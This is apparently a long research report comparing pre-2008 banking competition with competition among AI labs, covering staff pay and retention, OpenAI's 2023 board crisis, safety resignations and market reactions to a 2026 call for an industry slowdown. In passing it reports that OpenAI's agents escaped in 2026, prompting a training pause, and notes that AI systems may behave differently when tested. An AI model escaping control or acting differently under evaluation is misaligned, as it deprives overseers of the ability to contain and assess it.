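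Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after competition from Fitch increased but lower after competition from DBRS, a smaller agency, increased. More competition does not always seem to make agencies more generous. None of these studies covers the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, where a few large banks gave the agencies much of their business and could take it elsewhere.

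### Fast growth and the shareholders who liked it

If shareholders could recognise reckless growth, they would sell their shares in the banks pursuing it, and careful banks would be at less of a disadvantage. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2017) tested this in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, using four decades of data on listed US banks. They compared the quarter of banks whose lending had grown fastest with the quarter whose lending had grown slowest.

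At first the fast growers looked better, earning more on their assets and setting aside less money for bad loans. By the third year both differences had reversed. Fahlenbrach and colleagues report that over the three years after the growth, fast growers' shares trailed those of slow growers by more than 12 percentage points, after adjustment for general market movements, and were more likely to crash. Professional analysts had been too optimistic about the fast growers.

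This resembles the example of the two investment funds at the start of the report, except that the same bank often grew fast in some years and slowly in others. That difference matters for selection because, if markets steadily favoured a reckless type of bank, the fast growers ought to be a fairly stable group. Fahlenbrach and colleagues think it more likely that banks start from a real opportunity, and that both they and their investors then expect too much of it.

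Whole countries show a similar pattern. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong (2017) compared three-year growth in bank lending, relative to the size of the economy, with later returns on bank shares in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. After the largest booms (the top 5%), bank shares returned 37.3 percentage points less than a safe investment over the next three years. If the safe investment earned 5% in that time, shareholders lost about a third of their money.

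The average return here was negative, so it did not compensate shareholders for the risk of a crash. Because shareholders in a listed bank can sell on any trading day, those who stayed presumably failed to see the danger. Baron and Xiong conclude that giving shareholders more control over bankers is unlikely to prevent such booms, because shareholders did not object to the risks and may have encouraged them.

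Banks cannot easily profit from caution during credit booms. *Policies for Macrofinancial Stability* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and colleagues, 2012) notes that only a minority of credit booms have ended in crashes. A bank that pulls back from every boom will therefore usually give up business to avoid a crash that doesn't come.

### Warnings inside banks

Some people inside banks did object. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, opposed some of the large deals the firm pursued as it expanded in 2006 and 2007. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, later found that Lehman had raised its risk limit for 2007 from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion and had left its commercial property investments out of its stress tests. Lehman moved Antoncic to another job in 2007. Michael Gelband, who ran its bond business and had also argued against the expansion,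 left the same year. Lehman brought him back in June 2008, three months before it collapsed.

Paul Moore was responsible for checking that the British bank HBOS followed the regulator's rules. In 2004 he warned that the bank's controls had not kept up with its sales culture, and he lost his job soon afterwards. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason. The bank needed a rescue in 2008.

Both cases show that a risk manager could lose influence, or a job, by objecting at the wrong time. They are weaker evidence that heeding these warnings would have saved the banks. Lehman's most dangerous bets included commercial property and loans for company buy-outs, so home mortgages were only part of its trouble. Moore was most worried about sales to ordinary customers, whereas most of HBOS's later losses came from lending to companies and from its business abroad. Some risk managers must also have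 objected to loans that turned out well, but we seldom hear about them.

### What two careful banks gained

JPMorgan Chase began selling its subprime loans in late 2006 and mostly stayed out of the most complicated mortgage securities while its rivals earned large fees from them. When the crisis came, it was strong enough to buy two failing competitors, the investment bank Bear Stearns and the banking business of Washington Mutual. Wells Fargo, which had declined to make option mortgages, bought Wachovia, a bank that those loans had badly damaged. Holding back had lost both buyers business for a few years, but they benefited from it in the crisis and came out much larger.

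The rewards for caution were less clear than this suggests. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to a $13 billion settlement with the US authorities over mortgage securities. Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had sold many of these before JPMorgan bought the two banks, so it was paying partly for their conduct. Wells Fargo paid $2.09 billion in 2018 to settle claims that it had sold mortgages it knew contained misstated incomes. It had been strict about one product but apparently much less strict about others.

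Both examples are also banks that survived. They were huge and had many other sources of income, so neither needed subprime mortgages to stay in business. A small lender that made only mortgages could not have held back from subprime as easily, and one that closed in 2005 for lack of customers would not appear in accounts of who handled the crisis well.

### Whether the bankers knew

There are two broad explanations of why so many people made bad loans. They may have understood the danger but had good reasons to ignore it, since they earned fees immediately and someone else would bear the loss. Or they may have believed the loans were sound.

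*Why Housing?* (2012) takes the first view, arguing that the bubble grew out of a change in who packaged the loans. Private firms took over much of this business from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, knew more about the loans than investors did, and exploited that advantage for short-term gain.

If the people who packaged the loans knew a crash was coming, they should have been careful with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how mid-level managers in the securitisation business bought and sold their own homes. Managers who expected a crash could have sold a house or put off buying a bigger one in 2004–2006, but on average they did neither. Baron and Xiong note that some groups of managers bought second homes more aggressively than some comparison groups and did worse as a result.

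In separate work published in 2011, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that US bank chiefs had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and suffered very large losses too. Banks whose chiefs had the most to lose alongside other shareholders did no better than the rest, and possibly somewhat worse. These findings are hard to explain if the chiefs knew their banks were heading for disaster.

Lehman's own forecasts suggest that its analysts understood quite well what falling house prices would do but underestimated how likely they were. In August 2005 the analysts estimated that subprime loans would lose about 17% of their value in a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but they gave this scenario a probability of only 5%. Baron and Xiong describe a similar argument that the top investment banks in general were fully aware that a housing crash was possible but irrationally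 thought it very unlikely.

The evidence favours the explanation that insiders were confident about house prices, at least for the people who packaged the loans and ran the banks. It is weaker for brokers who dealt with borrowers directly. A manager could have this confidence and still know that many applications contained invented incomes, because rising prices would let borrowers sell or refinance before defaulting. A manager who bought a second home was betting on house prices, so the purchase doesn't show what they thought of the loan applications.

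The two explanations also overlap. People who earn their living from a boom have reasons to find optimistic arguments convincing, and they can believe them sincerely. Selection, as Alchian described it, doesn't require cynicism either. Sincere optimists will lend more than worried rivals and grow faster as long as prices rise, and after a few years they will run much of the industry.

The difference matters a lot for policy, though. Requiring lenders to keep part of every loan should work well to deter lenders who know a loan is bad, but it will do much less to deter those who would gladly have kept all of it.

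### How far this applies to AI labs

AI executives may also sincerely believe that their products are safe. A chief executive who thinks a new model is safe will release it sooner than one who has doubts, and will gain customers and funding in the meantime. If so, it would be a mistake to look only for cynical decisions, or to treat an executive's large shareholding as evidence of prudence, since bank chiefs also had large shareholdings before the crisis.

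The mortgage evidence also suggests watching how established labs respond when a less careful one enters the market. Established lenders changed their own standards after competitors arrived. A new lab could similarly lower the industry's standards without taking many customers, if established labs responded by shortening their tests.

Unlike AI labs, lenders had decades of records on who repays. They misjudged the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, but they could estimate its effects fairly well. Labs have no comparable record for the worst accidents they warn about, so neither they nor their funders can calculate the value of a safety test as a lender can for a credit check. Smaller AI failures, such as OpenAI's escaped agents, can be discovered much sooner than a bad mortgage, which may take two years to default.

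Labs also keep more of their risk than many mortgage lenders did. When a lab runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, customers and courts know whom to blame if the model does harm. A lab that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like a lender that sells its loans, because it loses control of how the model is used and may escape many of the consequences.

The biggest difference between mortgage lending and AI is probably that a bank could wait and still return to the market. A bank that stayed out in 2006 lost a year of business, but people still wanted mortgages in 2009, and no competitor had taken the market permanently. If an early lead in AI can last, as the race models suggest, a lab that pauses for two years may never catch up.

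JPMorgan and Wells Fargo gained because they survived a crisis that ruined their competitors. A serious but contained accident at one lab could help a more careful rival in the same way, particularly if customers could switch easily. But when a bank fails, another company can buy what is left, which would not be possible after the worst accidents that the labs describe.

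## How competition for staff rewards or punishes caution

A private lab's engineers, unlike its investors, can leave at a few weeks' notice. A lab that holds back could therefore lose staff long before it runs short of money, and their knowledge would help its rivals. Holding back could also attract staff, since many researchers say they fear the technology they are building. Banks competed for traders in a similar way before 2008, and economists have since modelled how such competition can make firms take more risk even when nobody intends it.

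### Paying for what a firm can measure

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) models workers who divide their effort between two tasks. The firm can measure one task, such as sales, and pay a bonus for it. It cannot measure the other, such as teamwork or long-term investment, so workers do it only because they care about it. Effort on one task makes the other more tiring, so a higher bonus increases sales but reduces teamwork or long-term investment. A sensible firm would therefore keep the bonus moderate.

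Competition makes this difficult because firms cannot tell which applicants are talented. In a made-up AI version, a unit of capability work and a unit of safety work are each worth $1 million to a lab, but the lab can measure only capability work. With the same effort, a talented engineer produces 0.3 more units of capability work than a less talented one, worth $300,000. Engineers personally value a unit of safety work at $700,000. Spending *a* units of effort on safety and *b* on capability costs them *a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2, in millions of dollars. The best bonus is then 50 cents for each dollar of measured output.

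Rival labs will bid until the talented engineer receives the whole $300,000. A bonus of 50 cents per dollar pays only half of that, so the other $150,000 must come as extra salary, and less talented engineers will claim to be talented to get it. A lab can deter them by offering a larger bonus and less extra salary. At 80 cents per dollar, the extra salary is only $60,000, which is too little to tempt them into a job with such a lopsided bonus.

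| Talented engineer's output | Bonus of 50 cents | Bonus of 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 0.5 units | 0.9 units |
| Safety work | 0.6 units | 0.4 units |

The lab gets more work in total, but the extra output is worth $60,000 less than the engineer's extra effort and lost satisfaction. If each unit of safety work is worth another $1 million to people outside the lab, the loss rises to $260,000.

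In the model, a moderate amount of competition is best, because a single dominant employer makes the opposite mistake and gives less talented workers too small a bonus. Bénabou and Tirole also consider a firm that can measure both tasks imperfectly. Competition then tends to favour the task that is easier to measure and the one at which talented people have the larger advantage. Better measures of safety work should therefore reduce the bias against it.

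Capability work seems much easier to measure than safety work. Benchmark scores, release dates and revenue are visible, while a good safety test may prevent an accident without anyone knowing. But labs pay their staff largely in shares, and one engineer's work barely affects the share price, so promotions and access to computing power may matter more than bonuses. AI researchers also differ a great deal in how much they care about safety, whereas the basic model assumes that everyone cares equally about the unmeasured task. A lab with a cautious reputation may attract people who will do safety work without a bonus.

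Competition for staff can also change a firm's business. Bénabou and Tirole quote a 2012 article by Mihir Desai, who argued that investment banks lost their best people to hedge funds and responded by trading more with their own money. Such trading and related investments grew from under 20% of revenue at the major investment banks in 1998 to 45% in 2006. The banks may also have increased this trading because they wanted the profits.

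### Leaving before the losses appear

In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2015) ask why employers did not stop their staff from taking tail risks. In their model, managers do not know their own ability at first. A risky project reveals it, but only if the manager stays until the project finishes.

Suppose half of all managers are able. A risky project earns $1 million under an able manager and nothing under an unable one, while a safe project earns $100,000 whoever runs it. Firms compete for managers, so each manager's pay next year equals what the firm expects to earn from them. If a manager leaves before the project ends, its result is weak evidence of their ability, so employers raise their estimate of the probability that the manager is able only to 60% after a success, or lower it only to 40% after a failure.

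| | Pay next year if the project succeeds | Pay next year if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager stays | $1 million | $100,000 | $550,000 |
| Manager leaves early | $600,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Many people would accept $50,000 less on average to avoid an even chance of earning only $100,000, so they leave. Their new employers put them on risky projects again, and incapable managers run half of those projects. This happens even though nobody has lied or gambled with the firm's money. Acharya and colleagues describe each firm as offering an "escape route" to its rivals' employees.

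If a firm promised all its managers $550,000 to keep them, a rival would offer the able ones up to $1 million, leaving the firm no profit to support the others. The model therefore predicts more risk-taking at institutions whose staff move more often.

AI researchers change jobs often, and an engineer who approved a weak safeguard may be working elsewhere when it fails. But the managers in this model accept lower average pay to protect their reputations, whereas rival labs have usually offered researchers more. Short stays could still hide who was responsible, whatever the reason for leaving. Large teams build AI models, so it may be hard to tell who made a mistake even if everyone stays.

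### When a losing bid raises a rival's risk

A bank can raise a competitor's risk by bidding up bankers' pay, even if it hires no one from that competitor. *The Case For Intervening In Bankers' Pay* (Thanassoulis, 2011) models banks of different sizes bidding for teams of bankers. The largest bank wins the best team because it has the most money for the team to invest, but it has to match what the next-largest bank would have paid.

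Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets and $190 billion of debt. The best team would earn a return of 10%, compared with 8% for the next-best team. A rival with $100 billion of assets would gain $2 billion from having the better team, so the larger bank must offer a bonus of about $2 billion, or 0.9% of its assets at the end of the year. The bonus lowers the investment loss that would get the bank into trouble from 5% to about 4.1%. If the rival grows to $150 billion of assets, it will bid up to $3 billion, which lowers the threshold to 3.7% at no cost to the rival.

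Just before the financial crisis, a year's pay at Goldman Sachs and at Morgan Stanley equalled about half of each bank's shareholder capital. Thanassoulis estimates that pay can raise a financial institution's risk of default by a quarter. That estimate covers the whole pay bill, some of which would exist without competition for staff.

Banks in the model prefer bonuses to fixed salaries because bonuses shrink in a bad year. Shares protect a lab even better, since the lab spends no extra cash when the share price falls. A pay war is therefore unlikely to bankrupt a lab that pays mostly in shares, but it can make a pause expensive. If a pause cut the share price by 30%, the lab would have to issue 43% more shares to keep new grants at the same value. Its existing funders would then own a smaller part of a company that had already lost value.

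### Pay offers and share grants

Meta's recruitment drive in 2025 pushed pay extremely high. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people received such offers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because, according to OODA Loop, he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached.

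By 2026 AI companies were also competing on how quickly they paid staff. Employees' shares usually vest, or become theirs, only after they have worked for a set time. According to Fortune (2026), Google and Meta offered researchers large packages that vested faster, so that some could turn them into cash within months. When staff left Thinking Machines, a younger lab, for OpenAI that January, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

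Faster vesting means employees give up less money by leaving, which should worsen the problem that Acharya and colleagues describe. Slower vesting keeps employees at the lab longer, but it also gives them a stake in its valuation. An engineer with a salary of $500,000 and $5 million of unsold shares would lose $1 million, or two years' salary, if a pause cut the valuation by 20%. The loss would be only on paper if the price later recovered, but that might not reassure an engineer who planned to sell that year.

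Owning shares can also discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

People who give their shares away may still want a high valuation, even if they don't want more personal wealth, because it would make their donation larger. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy and that the company matches shares its employees pledge.

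### OpenAI's staff against its board

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced its board to reverse its dismissal of Altman. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company had dismissed him on Friday the 17th, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, had offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised a place for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer offered to match their pay. Altman returned to his job within five days, and most of the directors left.

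The case is a poor test of whether staff punish caution, because the board was not clearly trying to slow anything down. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the directors had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Even the account that Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave in 2024 was about honesty more than speed: she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

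Money probably influenced many signatories. Employees were about to sell shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier that year, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. But about half of the staff had joined within the past year and would have had few shares to sell, although they could still hope to profit later. Comparing how often people with many shares and people with few signed the letter would probably reveal little, because more than 90% of staff signed and the two groups could hardly have differed much.

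Loyalty would explain why the signatories asked for Altman and Brockman by name. An employee who cared only about the share sale needed a chief executive whom investors trusted, though that week this person may also have been Altman. Many staff also objected that the directors had never given evidence for their accusations, and any employee might fear working for a board that dismissed people without explanation.

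Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, so simple loyalty to Altman cannot explain his signature. He said that he regretted his part in the board's action and had never meant to harm OpenAI, which suggests that he feared for the company itself. Others may have signed because they worried how colleagues would see them if they didn't, a pressure that would be strong in an office where only a few dozen people had not signed.

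Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning, so we do not know how many employees would have left. But the directors could not safely ignore the threat, because Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ the whole staff. If no company had been able to hire them all, the board would have had more time to explain itself or find a new chief executive.

The lesson for a lab that wants to pause is therefore only that its board could lose control if staff distrust its reasons and a funder is ready to hire them. Staff may react differently when a leader they trust gives a reason they accept. In July 2026, Altman himself paused training after OpenAI's agents escaped, and OpenAI employees were among those who petitioned for slower development that month.

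### Where researchers have moved

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that Anthropic kept a larger share of its staff than its competitors did, although until recently Anthropic had the strongest reputation for caution among the frontier labs. This suggests that staff do not generally leave cautious labs. The figures cover people whom the labs had hired at least two years earlier.

| Company | Still there after two years |
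|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Differences in the labs' sizes may explain part of this. If one lab had five times as many engineers as another and 2% of each lab's engineers moved to the other, the flow would be five to one even though neither lab was more attractive. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff made some imbalance likely. Its data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people don't always keep up to date.

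More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

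These ratios of hires to departures rise when a lab grows quickly, as well as when fewer of its staff leave. If two labs each lose 10 people out of 100, one that doubles in size must hire 110 and has a ratio of 11, while one that grows by a tenth hires 20 and has a ratio of 2. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If they grew at those rates in 2025, a rough calculation suggests that Anthropic lost about 4% of its average research and engineering staff that year and OpenAI about 14%. Growth therefore does not explain the whole difference between the two labs' ratios, although many of Anthropic's staff were also too new to have had much time to leave.

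DeepMind's staff losses seem to have little to do with caution. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in labs that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. In June 2026, two of DeepMind's best-known scientists left within a day of each other. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI.

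Meta's record suggests that money attracts people but has limits. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left over the previous year. That ratio was good for a large technology company, but well below those Zeki found at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic also loses senior people. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reports that three leading members of the team behind Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, left within two weeks, shortly before the company's share sale in November 2026. One of them, product head Cat Wu, joined OpenAI.

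### Whether caution attracts staff

The best evidence that caution attracts staff comes from safety specialists. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put more weight on safety. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, did so in August. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) describes Anthropic as still drawing such researchers away from OpenAI in January 2026, when it hired Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher there.

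The evidence is much weaker for other engineers. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's advantage to autonomy, flexible work, intellectual debate and the popularity of its Claude models among programmers, and does not mention safety. Staying was also a very good investment for people who turned down Meta in 2025. Anthropic's valuation rose about 28-fold, from about $62 billion in March 2025 to $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading, although new shares diluted the gain for each existing one. Either conviction or money could therefore explain why an employee stayed.

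Some people have given up money because of their concerns. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the initial training of AI models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his concern more credible than a warning from someone whose wealth depends on the company. Several Google researchers also resigned over safety, but after years of work, when they had presumably earned their shares.

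Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes his argument that researchers see the dangers and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He left the industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other staff to rethink their work.

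Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. People with similar views of the risk can therefore make opposite decisions about where to work, depending on whether they think they can do more good inside a lab.

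Counting resignations is a bad way to compare how careful labs are. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February because he could not reconcile the work with his values. A lab that never hired people worried about safety would have no resignations of this kind, while a lab that attracts them will have more employees who might resign over safety and who may hold it to a higher standard.

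The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 shows that concern extends well beyond a few people who resigned. More than 1,100 people had signed it when it appeared, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached about 1,200, which is about 6% of the number of researchers and engineers Zeki tracks, so most of that workforce did not sign, even if every signatory was a researcher or engineer. Some who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter but worried about their careers.

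The letter was also a limited challenge to management. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and agreed that development might need to slow. The signatories wanted a slowdown that covered every lab, so any of them could leave an employer that paused alone without contradicting the letter. We would learn more if a lab announced a costly pause of its own and published how many people then resigned, applied for jobs or accepted lower pay.

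### Whether departures make a lab less cautious

When cautious people leave, those who remain are less cautious on average. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would argue for delaying a dangerous model and 60 of them resign, the share who would argue for delay falls from 30% to about 26%. The loss could matter more if those 60 included the people who ran the safety tests or had the chief executive's attention.

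In a fast-growing lab, hiring affects the balance between cautious and less cautious staff more than departures do. At Anthropic's average growth rate, at least 60% of the researchers and engineers employed at the end of a year will have joined during that year. If new hires are less concerned about safety than the founders were, the lab's culture could change quickly without any resignations. A lab growing this fast could also replace 60 cautious researchers who left, if it wanted to.

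Where people go also matters. When Leike moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a safety researcher and a competitor gained one, so the effect on the industry depended on which lab was closer to building something dangerous and where he could achieve more. Coxon's departure removed a cautious person from the industry, but his job was to make models more capable. If many such people left a lab, their departures might slow its work but also leave its remaining staff less careful overall.

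Leike's resignation was at least partly a response to OpenAI becoming less willing to support his team's work. He said the team had already struggled for months to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team soon after he resigned, and his departure may have contributed to that, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

A public resignation can also put pressure on the people who stay. Coxon's announcement was viewed more than 115 million times, and Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers pressing for change at their own companies the following month. Coxon probably had more influence in the week he left than in his four months at Anthropic. But later resignations may attract less attention, and a lab that has lost most of its worried staff has fewer people to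 take up the complaint.

### If AI does more of the research

Staff can restrain or punish a lab only while it needs them. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the investor who writes as mhdempsey argues that staff are losing this power. AI is learning to do more of their work, so labs will be able to replace them more easily and a threat to resign will carry less weight. On this view, as labs depend less on researchers and more on capital, they will have less reason to keep researchers happy and more reason to please shareholders. Early in 2026, mhdempsey expected the shortage of safety researchers to last perhaps another 12 to 18 months.

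The essay's main example is a letter that hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed in support of Anthropic, which had refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk anyway, and OpenAI got the contract. This is a discouraging precedent, but the employees were opposing a government that did not depend on their work, so it is weaker evidence of what they could win from their own employers.

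AI labs were still competing hard for researchers in the summer of 2026, even though AI was doing a large part of the work. Automation had therefore not yet made the best researchers cheap to hire. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Huamani cites a finding by the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

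Partial automation can increase the bargaining power of the researchers who remain essential. Suppose ten researchers each contribute a tenth of a lab's progress, and AI then lets two of them direct all the work. Each of those two can now threaten half of the lab's progress by leaving, and the other eight have almost no leverage. The two may be senior, wealthy and closely tied to management, and they lose their power if AI becomes able to do their work too. Researchers may also find it harder to leave if much of their productivity comes from an internal model, unless a rival has one just as good.

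The essay is less convincing about safety researchers in particular. It predicts that they will soon be easier to replace, but also argues that safety work is the least likely to be fully automated, because people must check systems that may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Both could be true if labs replaced safety researchers with AI that did the job badly. This would be more likely if labs measured the quality of safety work poorly, since they might not notice that it had declined until something went wrong.

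If researchers lose their bargaining power, labs will also have less reason to fear that staff will leave during a pause. A board that dismissed a popular chief executive could survive a mass resignation threat like the one OpenAI staff made in their letter of November 2023, if AI could keep the company running. Customers and funders could still punish a lab for holding back.

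## How investors have responded when AI labs held back

In 2026, investors had two good chances to react to caution at an AI lab. Anthropic withheld its strongest model from general sale in April and raised $65 billion in May. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and AI shares fell around the world on the next trading day. Investors seem to have tolerated the first act of caution and punished the second, though withholding one model affects them very differently from slowing a whole industry.

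### How an event study works

Finance researchers usually measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected without it. The expected return normally comes from the share's past relationship with the market:

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return

Here *α* is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero, and *β* is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Researchers estimate both from a period before the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

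Suppose a listed lab announces that it will delay a model, and its shares fall 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. If *β* is 1.5 and *α* is zero, the expected return is −1.5% and the abnormal return is −2.5%. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the share moves on days without news. An abnormal fall of 2.5% would rarely happen by chance if the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, but it would be unremarkable if the standard deviation is 3%.

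Researchers therefore prefer to average many events. With 25 similar delays and a standard deviation of 3%, the standard error of the average is 0.6%, so an average fall of 2.5% would be hard to attribute to chance. But the events must be separate. If thirty chipmakers' shares fall on the same morning, that is closer to one event than to thirty, because whatever moved one probably moved the others.

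An event study also measures investors' reaction only to news that surprised them, and only to the extent that they believed it. If an announcement raises investors' estimate of the chance of an actual slowdown by 20 percentage points and shares fall 5%, investors are behaving as if a slowdown would cut the share price by about 25%.

The method needs a daily share price. OpenAI has none, and Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026. Before then, outsiders got a reliable price for either company only when it raised money or its staff sold shares, which usually happened months apart.

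### What would count as a penalty

Delay costs money even if every investor approves of it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, pushing back all of a company's future profits by six months lowers its value by about 5%. That cost may deter a manager from waiting, but it doesn't show that investors prefer reckless labs. Evidence that investors penalise caution would be a careful lab that raised less money, or raised it on worse terms, than a similar lab that went ahead.

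A lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous also signals to investors that the model is powerful, which could raise the lab's value even if investors dislike the delay.

The effect of holding back also depends on who is restrained. When one lab holds back alone, its rivals can take its customers, so this case most directly tests whether markets select against restraint. A slowdown that binds every lab delays revenue for all of them but leaves their relative positions much the same, and their suppliers may lose the most. Limits on how customers may use a model, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, need not slow development, but the lab loses particular sales and may anger the customer who wanted the forbidden use.

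### The market on 14 September 2026

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September. He proposed independent monitoring of models during development, regulation of the whole industry and global rules, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). Altman agreed the same day and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, also agreed.

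On Monday, AI-related shares fell in Asia, Europe and the United States. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers, closed down 5.86% (Seoul Shinmun, *미국 증시, 반도체 급락에 일제히 하락 마감*, 2026). Most of the other closing figures below come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and the morning figures come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

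| Company or index | Connection with AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SK Hynix | Makes memory chips | Down more than 6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chipmakers | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | Makes AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | −2% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies of all kinds | −0.5% |
| Meta | Develops models and buys chips | +1.4% (morning) |
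| Microsoft | Buys chips and part-owns OpenAI | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Owns Google DeepMind and buys chips | Up almost 2% (morning) |
| Adobe | Sells software that AI may replace | +5.3% |

Other bad news arrived at about the same time. An attack had closed a Saudi oil pipeline, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that traders saw an 88% chance of a rise in US interest rates that Wednesday, partly because of a high inflation figure published the previous Friday. Asian exchanges had closed for the weekend when the figure came out, so Monday was the first chance for investors in SK Hynix and SoftBank to respond to both that figure and the essay.

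SoftBank's fall is especially hard to interpret because Altman had also confirmed that weekend that OpenAI would delay its listing. Gavin and Nguyen report in *AI's most explosive hardware trades are hitting a wall* that SoftBank's shares dropped more than 12% in June after a newspaper reported that OpenAI might delay its listing. The listing news could therefore account for all of SoftBank's fall in September. However, investors had known about the possible delay since June, so Altman's confirmation should have surprised them less.

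### How unusual the fall was

Chip shares had been falling sharply for months. *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears* (The Star, 2026) reports that the SOX chip index lost 7.9% on 23 June, when investors were worried about debt-funded AI spending and US interest rates. The index lost 10% on another day that month and 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it also fell 6.4% on 4 December, the day after it passed 10,000 points.

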